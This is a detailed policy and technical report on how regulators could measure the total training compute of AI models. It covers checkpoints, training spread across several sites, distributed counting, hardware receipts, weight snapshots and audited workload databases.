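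Abandoned work raises the opposite problem, because operations that seemed to be part of a run can drop out of it. Suppose training goes wrong on the 10,000-chip cluster, and on day 30 the engineers restart from the day 25 checkpoint. The discarded five days took 1.7 × 10^24 operations, but none of them contributed to the final weights. The chips were training as usual, so their records for those days would be the same if the engineers had kept the results.

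A scheduler's record of how a job ended would not show whether the job contributed to the training run. A user may cancel a job because its results are useless, or because it has already saved a good checkpoint for the next job. On the SAKURAONE cluster, jobs that users cancelled took most of the chip time, while failed jobs took only 0.3%.

The same operations can also count towards two models. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and then makes two versions with 3 × 10^25 operations of further training each, each version has a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The two totals add up to 2.2 × 10^26, although the cluster performed only 1.4 × 10^26 operations. All the operations of a chip that took part only in the pre-training count towards both models.

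Evaluations use forward passes too. A chip that runs a model on a mathematics problem may be producing an answer for a test report, a customer or reinforcement learning. The kernels, weights and number of operations can be identical in all three cases, but only the computation for reinforcement learning is likely to count towards the model's training compute. The software that scores the answer and decides whether to train on it may run later, on another machine.

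## Runs that continue on, or span, separate clusters

Developers often move a training run to another cluster, for example when a larger one opens or a new stage of training needs different hardware. Some runs use several clusters at once. In both cases, no single cluster's records cover all of the run's operations.

### Saving, moving and reloading a run

A checkpoint holds what the software needs to continue training as if it had never stopped: the weights, the optimiser state, the step number and the position in the training data. It doesn't need the gradient, because the next backward pass calculates a new one. With 2 bytes for each weight and another 12 for its optimiser state, a checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 5.7 terabytes.

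To save a checkpoint, each chip copies its part of the model to its host's memory, and the hosts write the data to storage as files. To move the run, engineers copy the files to the new site, which takes about 8 minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link and two and a half hours over a 5-gigabit one. Each host there reads the data for its own chips, splitting it differently if the new cluster divides the model in another way. The host then copies the data into the chips' memory and launches the training kernels.

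The receiving chip records all this as a transfer of data into certain memory addresses, followed by ordinary training. Transferring 5.7 terabytes of random numbers would take just as long.

Several everyday events therefore look much the same to a chip.

| Event | What the host usually loads | Where the earlier training took place |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from a failure | The full checkpoint | Mostly on the same chips |
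| Planned move | The full checkpoint | On another cluster |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, often with a fresh optimiser state | Often on another cluster |
| Further training of downloaded weights | The weights, with a fresh optimiser state | At another organisation |

A fresh optimiser state suggests that a new stage has begun, but it doesn't show how large the previous one was. Reloading is also too common to be a useful warning sign. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports one interruption per 47,000 chip-hours while Meta trained its Muse Wonder models, or about one every 2.4 hours for a job on 20,000 chips.

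Earlier training can take far more compute than the new work. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers pre-trained over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The developers then fine-tuned it offline on 14.8 billion tokens, which takes about 6.4 × 10^21 operations. A perfect count from the fine-tuning chips would cover about 1.3% of the model's total. The developers also published intermediate checkpoints, so anyone can download one and continue training it.

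The step number in a checkpoint is not a reliable record of this history, because software writes it and may reset it to zero for a good reason, such as the start of reinforcement learning. A digital signature could prove that nobody had changed the file since it was signed, but not that the step number was correct. Even with a correct step number, calculating the total requires knowing the amount of work in each step, which varied during Covenant-72B's pre-training because the number of contributors changed between rounds.

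### Three clusters in turn

Suppose a developer trains one model on clusters A, B and C in turn. Each has 20,000 of the example chips and performs 4 × 10^25 operations for the run, which takes about 58 days:

3 × 4 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

| Record at the end of the run | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 2 × 10^21 | 0.002% |
| Cluster A's meter | 4 × 10^25 | 40% |
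| Cluster B's meter | 4 × 10^25 | 40% |
| Cluster C's meter | 4 × 10^25 | 40% |
| The developer's log of all three stages | 1.2 × 10^26 | 120% |

The model is over the threshold in California and New York because both states count later training toward the total. It passes 10^26 about 29 days after training starts on cluster C, when C's meter reads only 2 × 10^25. By then, the chips in cluster A may have been running other work for almost three months.

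If a different company operates each site, each can accurately report recording 4 × 10^25 operations for this customer. The same records would also fit three unrelated models, each well below 10^26. Distinguishing one model from three requires the developer's log or a way to link the three jobs across the operators' records. The EU's threshold is easier to check because 4 × 10^25 is four times that limit. Any one operator could establish that the model had passed it, provided all the work that operator recorded went into one model.

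### Whether weights reveal their own history

The weights that arrived at cluster C give an inspector there only limited evidence of the missing 8 × 10^25 operations. More training usually makes a model better, but its test scores also depend on the data and the training method. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which is almost the same size and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6%, even though Covenant-72B was trained with little more than half as much computation.

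The distance the weights have moved is no better a measure of compute, because it depends on the learning rate, which scales each gradient step. Over Covenant-72B's main training schedule, the learning rate fell from 1.2 × 10^-4 to 1.2 × 10^-5. A step at the end therefore moved the weights roughly a tenth as far as one at the peak, for the same number of operations per token. With a learning rate of zero, the chips would do the same arithmetic without changing the weights.

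Weights can, however, reveal that two models are related. Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford developed a test for this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). The test relies on the order of the units inside a layer being arbitrary. Shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change how the model behaves, and random starting weights make every order equally likely. So if two models started from separate random weights, the order of units in one should have no relation to the order in the other.

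The test measures how similar the two models' weights are, then repeats the measurement with many shuffled copies of one model. If the models are independent, the probability that the original order matches better than all of 99 shuffled copies is at most 1 in 100. Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs of 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked after long fine-tuning. A second version, which compares the models' internal activations, can also handle changes in design. It identified the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

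*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena, 2025) presents another method, which needs only the models' outputs. It compares how often a suspected parent and child agree on the next token, given the same prompts, with how often the child agrees with unrelated models. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90–95% of the pairs the test flagged were related, and the test found 80–90% of the related pairs.

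Showing that one model descends from another does not measure the compute used to train it. A test might establish that the weights leaving cluster C descend from those that left cluster B, but the result would be the same whether training on C lasted a day or two months. The test also does not measure the compute used to train the parent, and it requires access to the parent or at least to its outputs. Distillation is a further problem for tests that compare weights, because a student model that starts from random weights is independent of its teacher by Zhu and colleagues' definition, even where the EU guidelines add the teacher's compute to the student's total.

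A descent test can confirm a link between two counts. If cluster B's operator has a reliable count for the parent model and cluster C's operator has one for the child, evidence of descent is a reason to add the two counts.

### Training on several sites at once

The three clusters could also train the model at the same time and finish in about 58 days instead of 174. Electricity is one of the main reasons to do this. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to obtain in one place. Power and cooling limits are now pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres, according to Shilov's (2026) *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, and Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks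 to join sites in different regions. (Meta's Prometheus, with hundreds of thousands of chips in several connected buildings, is all in New Albany, Ohio.)

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of multi-site run that people often confuse. In what they call distributed training, one organisation coordinates distant clusters, while in decentralised training a community contributes the chips and no central body is in charge. Frontier developers already use distributed training in this sense. They give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, although the distances between the data centres are not public. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's chips and training time, mentioned earlier, would give between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations at the example chip's rate.

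Ordinary data parallelism combines gradients at every step, which takes very fast links between sites. DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, needs far less traffic. Every site starts with the same weights and trains its own replica for many steps, each with its own data. The sites then compare where they have ended up:

outer gradient = [(w − w₁) + (w − w₂) + … + (w − w_M)] ÷ M

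Here w is a weight's value at the last exchange, w₁ is its value at the first site after the local steps, and M is the number of sites. If a weight started at 5.0 and two sites moved it to 4.6 and 4.8, the differences are 0.4 and 0.2, so the outer gradient is 0.3. Subtracting this from 5.0 gives 4.7, the average of the two sites' values. DiLoCo works better when this outer step also includes momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier exchanges. All sites then continue from the new shared value.

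With 500 local steps between exchanges, traffic falls by a factor of 500. Streaming DiLoCo also spreads the traffic out by dividing the weights into fragments and exchanging them at different times while training continues. Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, which reduces traffic further by sending only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 numbers. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 it would take at 32 bits per number. Anything left out stays in a local buffer and can go into a later exchange. Sites exchange changes only once every 30 steps, so total traffic is about 4,400 times lower than if each site sent a full 32-bit gradient at every step.

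Google DeepMind's latest version, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), lets sites train without waiting for one another. In a simulation with eight data centres, it needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Google DeepMind also used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In tests with Gemma 4 models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

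Community runs are much smaller than the frontier. The operation counts below come from the 6 × parameters × tokens formula.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.06% |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.5% |
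| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.03% |

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind in both model size and compute. Its contributors' chips trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds on the exchange, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, from the American start-up Prime Intellect, the figure was about 82%, because chips trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes on the exchange. According to *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors, mostly with consumer chips, trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days using pipeline parallelism instead, and compression cut the traffic between stages about a hundredfold.

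Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out, because remote chips only need to receive new weights occasionally and send back text. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 collected rollouts from a community network that used four times as much compute as the chips doing the training.

### Can these methods reach the frontier?

The training of GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 suggests that companies with several large data centres already train models across multiple sites. Low-communication methods could let them do this over slower links and longer distances. It is much less certain whether a community could do the same.

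Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers such training technically feasible. The largest community projects used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs, but their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, the community projects would catch up in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough chips this decade. A network as powerful as Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak rate. One with as much hardware investment as Bitcoin could reach 3 × 10^27.

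The methods also reduce model quality somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight with DiLoCo has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued to 10,000 sites, a run would need six times as many operations to match a centralised one. A model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train in one data centre would then take 1.2 × 10^26, which could put it over a legal threshold that the centralised run stayed below.

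Small-scale tests also find a penalty. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested low-communication methods with up to 128 workers, and all of them got worse relative to ordinary data parallelism as workers were added. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which tested slow links, eight workers exchanged updates every 1,000 local steps instead of every 100. This raised chip utilisation from 36% to 85% in one setting, but perplexity, a measure of prediction error, worsened from 18.65 to 28.17.

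The penalty may shrink as models grow. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, using eight groups of chips, matched data parallelism at 2, 5 and 9 billion weights and compared better at larger scales. Those models are still far smaller than frontier models, and coordinating eight groups under one company's control is much easier than coordinating thousands of volunteers. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, its larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a centralised setting, which is probably a sign that decentralised training still has drawbacks.

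Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written soon after the 2024 veto of SB 1047, an earlier Californian AI bill, argued that multi-site training could hide the full scale of a run from the state. The essay listed open questions, such as whether a run could span data centres with different owners or mix different types of chip. Both have since worked at modest scale. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, and Google DeepMind has combined two generations of its own chips in one run.

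### The view from inside one site

Under plain DiLoCo, a chip spends nearly all its time on ordinary local training, running the usual kernels and exchanging gradients or shards with other chips at its site. Once every 30 or 500 steps, new values for the weights arrive from outside. This update is the same size whether the other sites have ten chips or ten thousand, and it contains no built-in record of how many steps they took. It suggests that other machines are involved but doesn't prove it, because a host also overwrites the weights when it reloads a checkpoint after a failure.

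Some designs leave more evidence of a run's size. In Covenant-72B, each contributor split the model across at least eight chips, so the local exchanges between those chips would suggest a group of about that size. But each contributor also downloaded the other contributors' updates separately, and its host could have counted up to 20 in a round. That count gives the number of contributors, not chips, because some contributors used more hardware than the minimum.

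In Decoupled DiLoCo, the data a chip receives does not reveal even the number of sites. Each group of chips, called a learner, sends its fragments to a central program, the syncer, which combines the learners' fragments and returns a single result. With the settings Douillard, Rush and colleagues used, each learner sends one of 24 fragments at every step, so outside updates arrive constantly. Learners communicate directly with one another only when one needs a copy of the current weights to rejoin after a long failure.

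The number of learners can also change during the run. One experiment started with four learners and added up to 12 more whenever spare chips were available. Training took 62% as long, but the total number of operations stayed the same. A chip in one of the original four learners therefore did less work than it would have without the added learners.

The syncer is better placed to calculate the total. Every learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update, and the syncer uses these figures to set how much each contribution counts. Adding up the tokens and allowing 6 operations for each weight and token would give a good estimate of the compute for that stage of training. But the syncer runs on ordinary processors, not accelerators, and the token counts come from the learners' own software.

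## How records from many chips could be added up

To find a run's total compute, someone has to collect a count from every chip that contributed and add each count exactly once. In the 1980s, computer scientists studied a simpler form of this problem, which was whether the machines in a network can work out how many of them there are.

### Counting the machines in a ring

Suppose identical processors sit in a ring. They run the same program, start in the same state, make no random choices and have no serial numbers. At each step, every processor sends a message to its neighbours and then updates its state based on the messages it receives. Because the processors start alike, they all send and receive the same messages and move to the same new state, so they remain identical after every step.

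The argument holds for a ring of any length. Processors in a ring of N go through exactly the same states as processors in a ring of 2N, so no program can count the processors correctly in both. For example, a program that stops and outputs 4 in a ring of four will also stop and output 4 in a ring of eight.

Chips in a training run hold different data, but that alone does not let them compute a total. Suppose four processors in a ring hold the numbers 3, 1, 7 and 5, and eight processors in another ring hold the same sequence twice. Each processor in the larger ring receives the same information as its counterpart in the smaller one, but the numbers add up to 16 in the smaller ring and 32 in the larger. Processors without identities therefore cannot compute the sum unless they are given the ring's size in advance. *Computing on an Anonymous Ring*, by Attiya, Snir and Warmuth, works out exactly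 which functions such processors can compute when they have the size, and the sum is one of them. A ring all-reduce also needs the size, and it stops after the right number of steps because the launch software has supplied the number of chips.

Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh devised a method in which each processor in a ring picks a random identity and sends it round with a counter that goes up by one at each processor. When a processor's own identity comes back, the counter equals the number of processors in the ring. The answer can be wrong if two processors pick the same identity, and every algorithm of this kind has some chance of error. But if each identity is 16 random bytes, the chance that any two of a million processors match is less than 1 in 10^26.

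Giving each processor a unique identity in advance removes even that risk. *The Bit Complexity of Randomized Leader Election on a Ring* (Abrahamson, Adler and colleagues, 1986) shows that processors with such identities can choose a leader without knowing how many of them there are. The leader can then count the others. The secret keys that data-centre chips already use for attestation provide suitable identities.

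Adding up the records gives a count of the processors that shared their identities with one another. As in an all-reduce, one participant may pass on a sum that already includes many other chips' work. To find those chips, an analyst needs a record of where each participant's numbers came from.

### Receipts

In the FlexHEG design described by Petrie and colleagues, whenever a chip sends out activations, gradients or a shard of the weights, the secure processor beside it would add a signed receipt for the computation that produced them. The receiving chip's secure processor would use that receipt when issuing its own. Someone with the finished weights could then follow the receipts back to the random starting weights and add up the operations along the way. This would still work if the run moved to another cluster, as long as the receipts moved with the checkpoint.

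A secure processor could reduce the detailed history to a short final receipt, a signed statement that the model with a certain hash took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a regulator would learn nothing about the model's design. An operator could also combine a month of receipts from a group of chips that did not take part in the training to show that they had run only physics simulations or had stood idle.

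### Double counting

Adding up receipts is harder than it sounds, because chips in a training run send results back and forth. Suppose two chips each do 10 units of work per step and then exchange results. The obvious method is for each chip to keep one running total and add the total it receives:

new total = (own total + 10) + (other chip's total + 10)

After the first step, each chip has a total of 10 + 10 = 20, which is correct. At the second step, each chip adds 10 units to its total, making 30, and the chips add the two totals to get 60, although they have done only 40 units between them. Both totals include the 20 units from the first step, so the sum counts them twice. After the third step, the method gives 140, but the correct total is 60.

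The error grows much faster in a larger group. The 1,024 replicas in an earlier example together perform 4.0 × 10^17 operations per step. If each chip kept one running total, the sum of those totals would pass 10^26 at the fourth step, a few seconds into training, when the true total would be 1.6 × 10^18.

Petrie and Aarne avoid the problem by keeping a separate count for every accelerator. At the start, the operator switches each accelerator off and on again to erase its memory. Its secure device then creates a new session identity with a count of zero. The device keeps a log with one line per accelerator and sends the whole log ahead of any outgoing data. When data arrive, the receiving device compares the incoming log with its own. It copies any lines it lacks, and where both logs list the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.

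| After step | Work done | One running total per chip | Log with one count per accelerator | Sum of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | A: 10, B: 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | A: 20, B: 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 140 | A: 30, B: 30 | 60 |

When two logs have different counts for the same chip, keeping the higher one works because a chip's own count never falls. If one log lists 10 units for chip A and another lists 30, the 30 already includes the 10. The same log can also arrive by several routes, as can happen in a ring or a tree, without changing the result.

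A chip's log may omit work that other chips have done since they last sent data, but that work can't have affected the numbers the chip holds. Long transfers need a small correction because a chip may keep computing after it has sent its log but before it has finished sending the data. Petrie and Aarne would add an allowance to the count in advance and stop the transfer if the chip exceeded that allowance. The allowance doesn't accumulate across transfers, because other devices keep the highest value instead of adding it to an earlier one.

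Switches that add up gradients, such as those with Nvidia's SHARP, would also need secure devices, because otherwise the sum would leave the switch with no log attached.

### The size of the log

Each line of the log needs 16 bytes for the identity and 12 for the count, so a log of a million sources takes up roughly 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange. That seems right if the log is sent once per all-reduce, but not if it is sent with every message. In the ring of 32,768 chips described earlier, each piece of the gradient is 0.12 megabytes, while the log would be about 0.9 megabytes. They suggest that some devices could summarise groups of counts, which would help as long as no accelerator belongs to two groups.

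A full record of the chips' instructions would be far larger. Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator runs 10 kernels per second and that each kernel takes 1 kilobyte to describe. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then produce 1 gigabyte per second, or about 8.6 petabytes in 100 days. With a million accelerators, the record would grow by 10 gigabytes per second, faster than a solid-state drive can write. The devices would have to divide the record among themselves and check it in parts, perhaps each time the software saved a checkpoint.

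### Data from outside the system

Receipts cover only data that came from another chip with a secure device. A training run also takes in text, users' messages and sometimes a checkpoint from elsewhere, and any of these may contain the results of earlier computation. The 5 trillion tokens of synthetic text in an earlier example took 10^24 operations to generate, but they reach the training chips as ordinary text. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues listed computation hidden in supposed training data as an open problem, but thought it could be solved if developers kept verifiable records of the data for inspection.

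In the 2025 design, the device logs the size and a 32-byte hash of outside data each time they enter. An auditor could examine samples of a dataset, trace their sources and sign a statement that people wrote the text. The device, or anyone who reads the log later, could then check the auditor's hash against the one in the log. Small amounts of data could enter without explanation, but the device would keep a running total of them.

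Petrie and Aarne also consider a waiting period. The device would accept outside data only with evidence that the same hash had existed for some time, such as a months-old entry in a public blockchain. In their example, chips stop at 10^26 operations per workload. With a three-month wait before each restart from a checkpoint, a model would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27. They suggest that a delay of seconds might be enough for work that runs in parallel. That would badly slow ordinary data parallelism, but low-communication methods tolerate much longer delays. A waiting period would also delay a lot of legitimate work, such as fine-tuning a model on last week's news.

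If the chips that generate synthetic text also have secure devices, the text can carry a receipt, which makes it easier to handle. Petrie and Aarne note that their count may miss work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating a chain of reasoning. It is up to lawmakers to decide whether a threshold should include those attempts.

### Possible influence and actual contribution

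The log counts every operation that could have influenced the data, whether or not it did. The earlier formula for total compute multiplied each chip's count c by a, the fraction of the chip's work that belonged to the run. The log in effect sets every a to 1. If a chip spends half its time answering customers' questions and half training, and the operator does not restart it in between, the model's total includes all of the chip's operations.

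The same thing can happen with discarded work, such as the five days of training that engineers threw away on the 10,000-chip cluster in an earlier example. If the chips keep their session identities, their counts still include those five days. To exclude those days, the operator would have to restart the chips and load the older checkpoint together with the log from the same day as that checkpoint.

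Experiments can inflate the total much more. Suppose a developer runs 200 experiments of 10^23 operations each to choose a learning rate, then trains the final model with 9 × 10^25 operations. If the chips that ran the experiments send the chosen value directly to the training chips, the logged total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, but if an engineer types in the same value, it counts as a few bytes of outside data and the total stays at 9 × 10^25. The EU guidelines probably exclude such experiments, but a secure device cannot apply that distinction.

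An overestimate is still useful. If every input has a receipt or a satisfactory explanation, the log's total is an upper bound on the training compute so far, a bound that no group of chips can obtain from its own counters. A total of 8 × 10^25 would be strong evidence that a model was below 10^26, but if the total were 1.1 × 10^26, the developer would need more detailed records to settle the question.

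One source of such detail is a declared compute graph, which lists every operation and the data it used. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the secure device could check the list by recomputing randomly chosen parts of the results. An analyst could then trace the path from the data to the weights and leave out unrelated work. This method requires the much larger record described above, and Petrie and Aarne say it still needs significant research.

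### Snapshots of the weights

Receipts depend on a device that monitors everything a chip sends and receives. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a scheme that relies less on the chip and more on the developer's records. At random times, perhaps once every ten days, the chip's firmware would briefly pause the chip and copy its shard of the weights to the host's storage. The firmware would also hash the copy, then either save the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to or sign it and send it to a server the inspectors trust.

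The developer would keep a training transcript for each model, containing the training data in order, the settings (including the random seed) and intermediate checkpoints. For every hash of weights that a chip has saved, the developer would have to supply the transcript of the run that produced those weights.

A single shard is of little use without the transcript. Shavit writes that the inspector would not know the values in the rest of the model, "or even how many other weight shards there are". But a shard contains millions or billions of numbers that result almost inevitably from one particular set of data and settings. Shavit considers it plausible, though not proven, that a developer could not find a second credible transcript that led to the same numbers. If so, the shard ties the chip to one transcript. The transcript gives the size of the model and the number of training tokens,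 so total compute can be calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

Checking a transcript is difficult. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and the result would probably not match exactly. Developers would also refuse to hand over their data and weights. Shavit proposes building on Proof-of-Learning, a type of protocol in which a verifier repeats selected stretches of training between checkpoints. The scheme needs a new version that also keeps the data confidential, and Shavit describes this as an unsolved technical problem.

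Chips could report their hashes remotely, but an owner with unlimited physical access might defeat the protections. Inspectors would therefore examine a random sample of chips, either on site or at a neutral location. They would check that each chip's serial number matches the one they requested, read the saved hashes and look for signs of tampering. To draw a fair sample, they would need a complete list of the owner's chips, and Shavit proposes compiling it by tracking chips from the factory onwards.

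### How many chips to inspect

Suppose inspectors want to detect any run above H operations with probability p. The probability that one randomly chosen chip holds a relevant snapshot is:

q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

Here a is the number of operations a chip performs per day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips the developer owns. H ÷ (a × T) is therefore the number of chips the run needs, and dividing by C gives their share of the stock. The last part of the formula is the probability that a chip has saved at least one snapshot during a monitoring period of Tₘ days, if it saves f per day on average. Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect in each period is:

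s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)] × Tₘ ÷ T

One of Shavit's examples is a year-long run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations by a developer with 100,000 chips. Each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, so the run needs about 4,030 chips, or 4% of the stock. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run will save at least one during a 30-day monitoring period, so q, the share of the developer's chips that hold a snapshot from the run, is about 3.8%. For a 90% chance of detecting the run within the year, inspectors have to examine about 60 chips, or about five per period.

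That figure assumes that the chips work at their full peak rate, which makes the run harder to find because it needs fewer of them. At 40% utilisation, the run would need about 10,100 chips, and about 23 inspections a year would be enough. Shortening the run makes little difference. If the developer finished in 90 days, the run would need four times as many chips but would appear in only three monitoring periods, and the formula gives about 55 inspections a year.

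The most important assumption is that the run uses at least twice the threshold H, or 2.54 × 10^26 operations in this example. Shavit doesn't guarantee detection of smaller runs. A snapshot from before the run passed H doesn't prove that the run exceeded H, because the developer could have stopped there, so a run that stops just above H might leave no incriminating snapshot. Inspectors could set H to half the legal limit, but they would need about twice as many inspections.

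Smaller runs are much harder to find. For a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold, Shavit gives a figure of 771 inspections a year among the same 100,000 chips. For a run the size of GPT-3's, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the figure is 24,300, almost a quarter of the chips.

More inspections would not close some other gaps. Firmware cannot reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so Shavit accepts that owners would have to exempt some chips from taking snapshots. The guarantee does not cover those chips. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features. And a transcript lists the training data but not the computation used to produce it, so synthetic text is a problem for transcripts as it is for receipts.

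### Linking the records of cloud providers

Companies that rent out chips already have some of the information needed to calculate a total. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose combining these companies' records to find training runs split across several providers. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each verifies its customers' identities, and that each records the chips, time and network traffic of every job. Providers would report large jobs to a central body, identifying each customer by a code instead of a name.

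The method first labels a job as training if the customer declares it to be training, and as potential training if its operations, speed or network bandwidth exceed set levels. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a reporting level of 10^24, because many smaller jobs can add up to a large run. They accept false alarms in order to miss fewer runs.

The central body then adds up each customer's potential training jobs in every possible time interval. It includes jobs that run one after another, and jobs that run at the same time if they exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined compute or speed is too high, it flags the customer for inspection. For the earlier run on clusters A, B and C, the three operators' reports would share a customer code, and the compute they list would add up to 1.2 × 10^26.

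The algorithm would also flag a customer who had trained three unrelated models on those clusters. It produces a list of customers to inspect, so someone would still have to check the developer's files to learn which jobs went into which model. The speed test is even broader. Seferis and Fist would set it so that no one could train a frontier model in less than three or four years without being flagged. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations per second, which is the useful output of about 2,600 of the example chips. Every leading AI company exceeds this by a wide margin, and their experiments alone would probably keep them permanently on the list. The method is better suited to finding unknown large developers than to measuring a known developer's training run.

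Seferis and Fist say the method would fail in one case, when the parts of a run exchange almost no data, such as when a developer trains experts separately and joins them at the end. They argue that a frontier-scale run would still leave a visible pattern even if its ordinary traffic fell a thousandfold. Later results partly support them. In Google DeepMind's simulation of eight data centres, 0.84 gigabits per second still comes to about 9 terabytes a day. But they also treat any outside traffic from a training job as suspicious, and such traffic is a weaker sign now that developers train across sites and collect rollouts from remote chips.

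Seferis and Fist did not test the algorithm on real job records, so their case rests entirely on assumptions. It also depends on the provider and the developer being different companies. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer like this could report that 80% of a facility was running inference when all of it was training one model.

### A database of every workload

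For a company's own chips, the most direct record is an internal log that outsiders can audit. Dean and Larsen propose that each AI company keep a database of all its computing. Every entry would give the chip-hours, chip type, time window and user. Entries for research jobs would also list the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs it launched. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify it.

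The database is meant to measure how a company divides its compute, for instance between research that makes models more capable and service to customers. To find a run's total, an analyst would instead have to pick out every job that led to one set of weights, convert each job's chip-hours into operations and add up the results. One sample entry is a research job of 96,000 chip-hours, which would be 1.4 × 10^23 operations at the example chip's rate. The job ran on a newer and faster chip, so the true figure would be higher, and it would also depend on utilisation.

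Picking out the right jobs would be harder than converting them. The proposed format identifies the model in entries for inference but not in entries for research and development, which include training. An analyst would therefore have to reconstruct a model's history from code, datasets and links between jobs. Adding two fields, for the checkpoint a job loaded and the one it saved, would make this much easier.

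Dean and Larsen say that their basic version would not withstand a company determined to mislead. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. This is their own estimate, and it applies to a company's overall use of compute. For a developer that performs 10^27 operations a year, 6% is 6 × 10^25 operations, more than half of California's threshold. An error of that size would matter little for the company's yearly shares but could hide most of a frontier run. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

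A database of this kind misses the compute of any chip that isn't on its list. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research can be evaded in the same way, by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland takes this as a reason to begin with audited disclosures of all compute. This evasion is also why auditors need purchase records, electricity bills or inspections to confirm that no building is missing.

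Auditors would also want to check individual entries. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) investigates doing this by comparing a chip's declared work with the electric current it draws. This could expose a training job listed as something else. However, a current reading, like an operation count, covers one chip and does not identify the model.

### How close the methods are to use

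Companies could start a workload database soonest, because it needs software and staff but no new chips. Seferis and Fist believe that most of the technology for linking providers' records also exists, and that the main obstacle is getting countries with different laws to agree.

Hardware will take longer. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts. It cost under $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor, but was not meant to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if a manufacturer built the devices into its accelerators, those accelerators would displace older chips in frontier training 3.7 to 7.9 years after the work began. Replacing the network cards in existing servers might be quicker. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described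 non-expert, concluded on 1 December that the tools for verifying a treaty "aren't ready to deploy today".

| Method | Information it needs | Who or what must be trustworthy | What it can miss or get wrong | What outsiders learn | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | A log with every transfer between chips, and an explanation of outside data | The secure devices and their makers; auditors of outside data | Computation behind outside data; can include unrelated work | As little as "below 10^26" | Design and early prototype |
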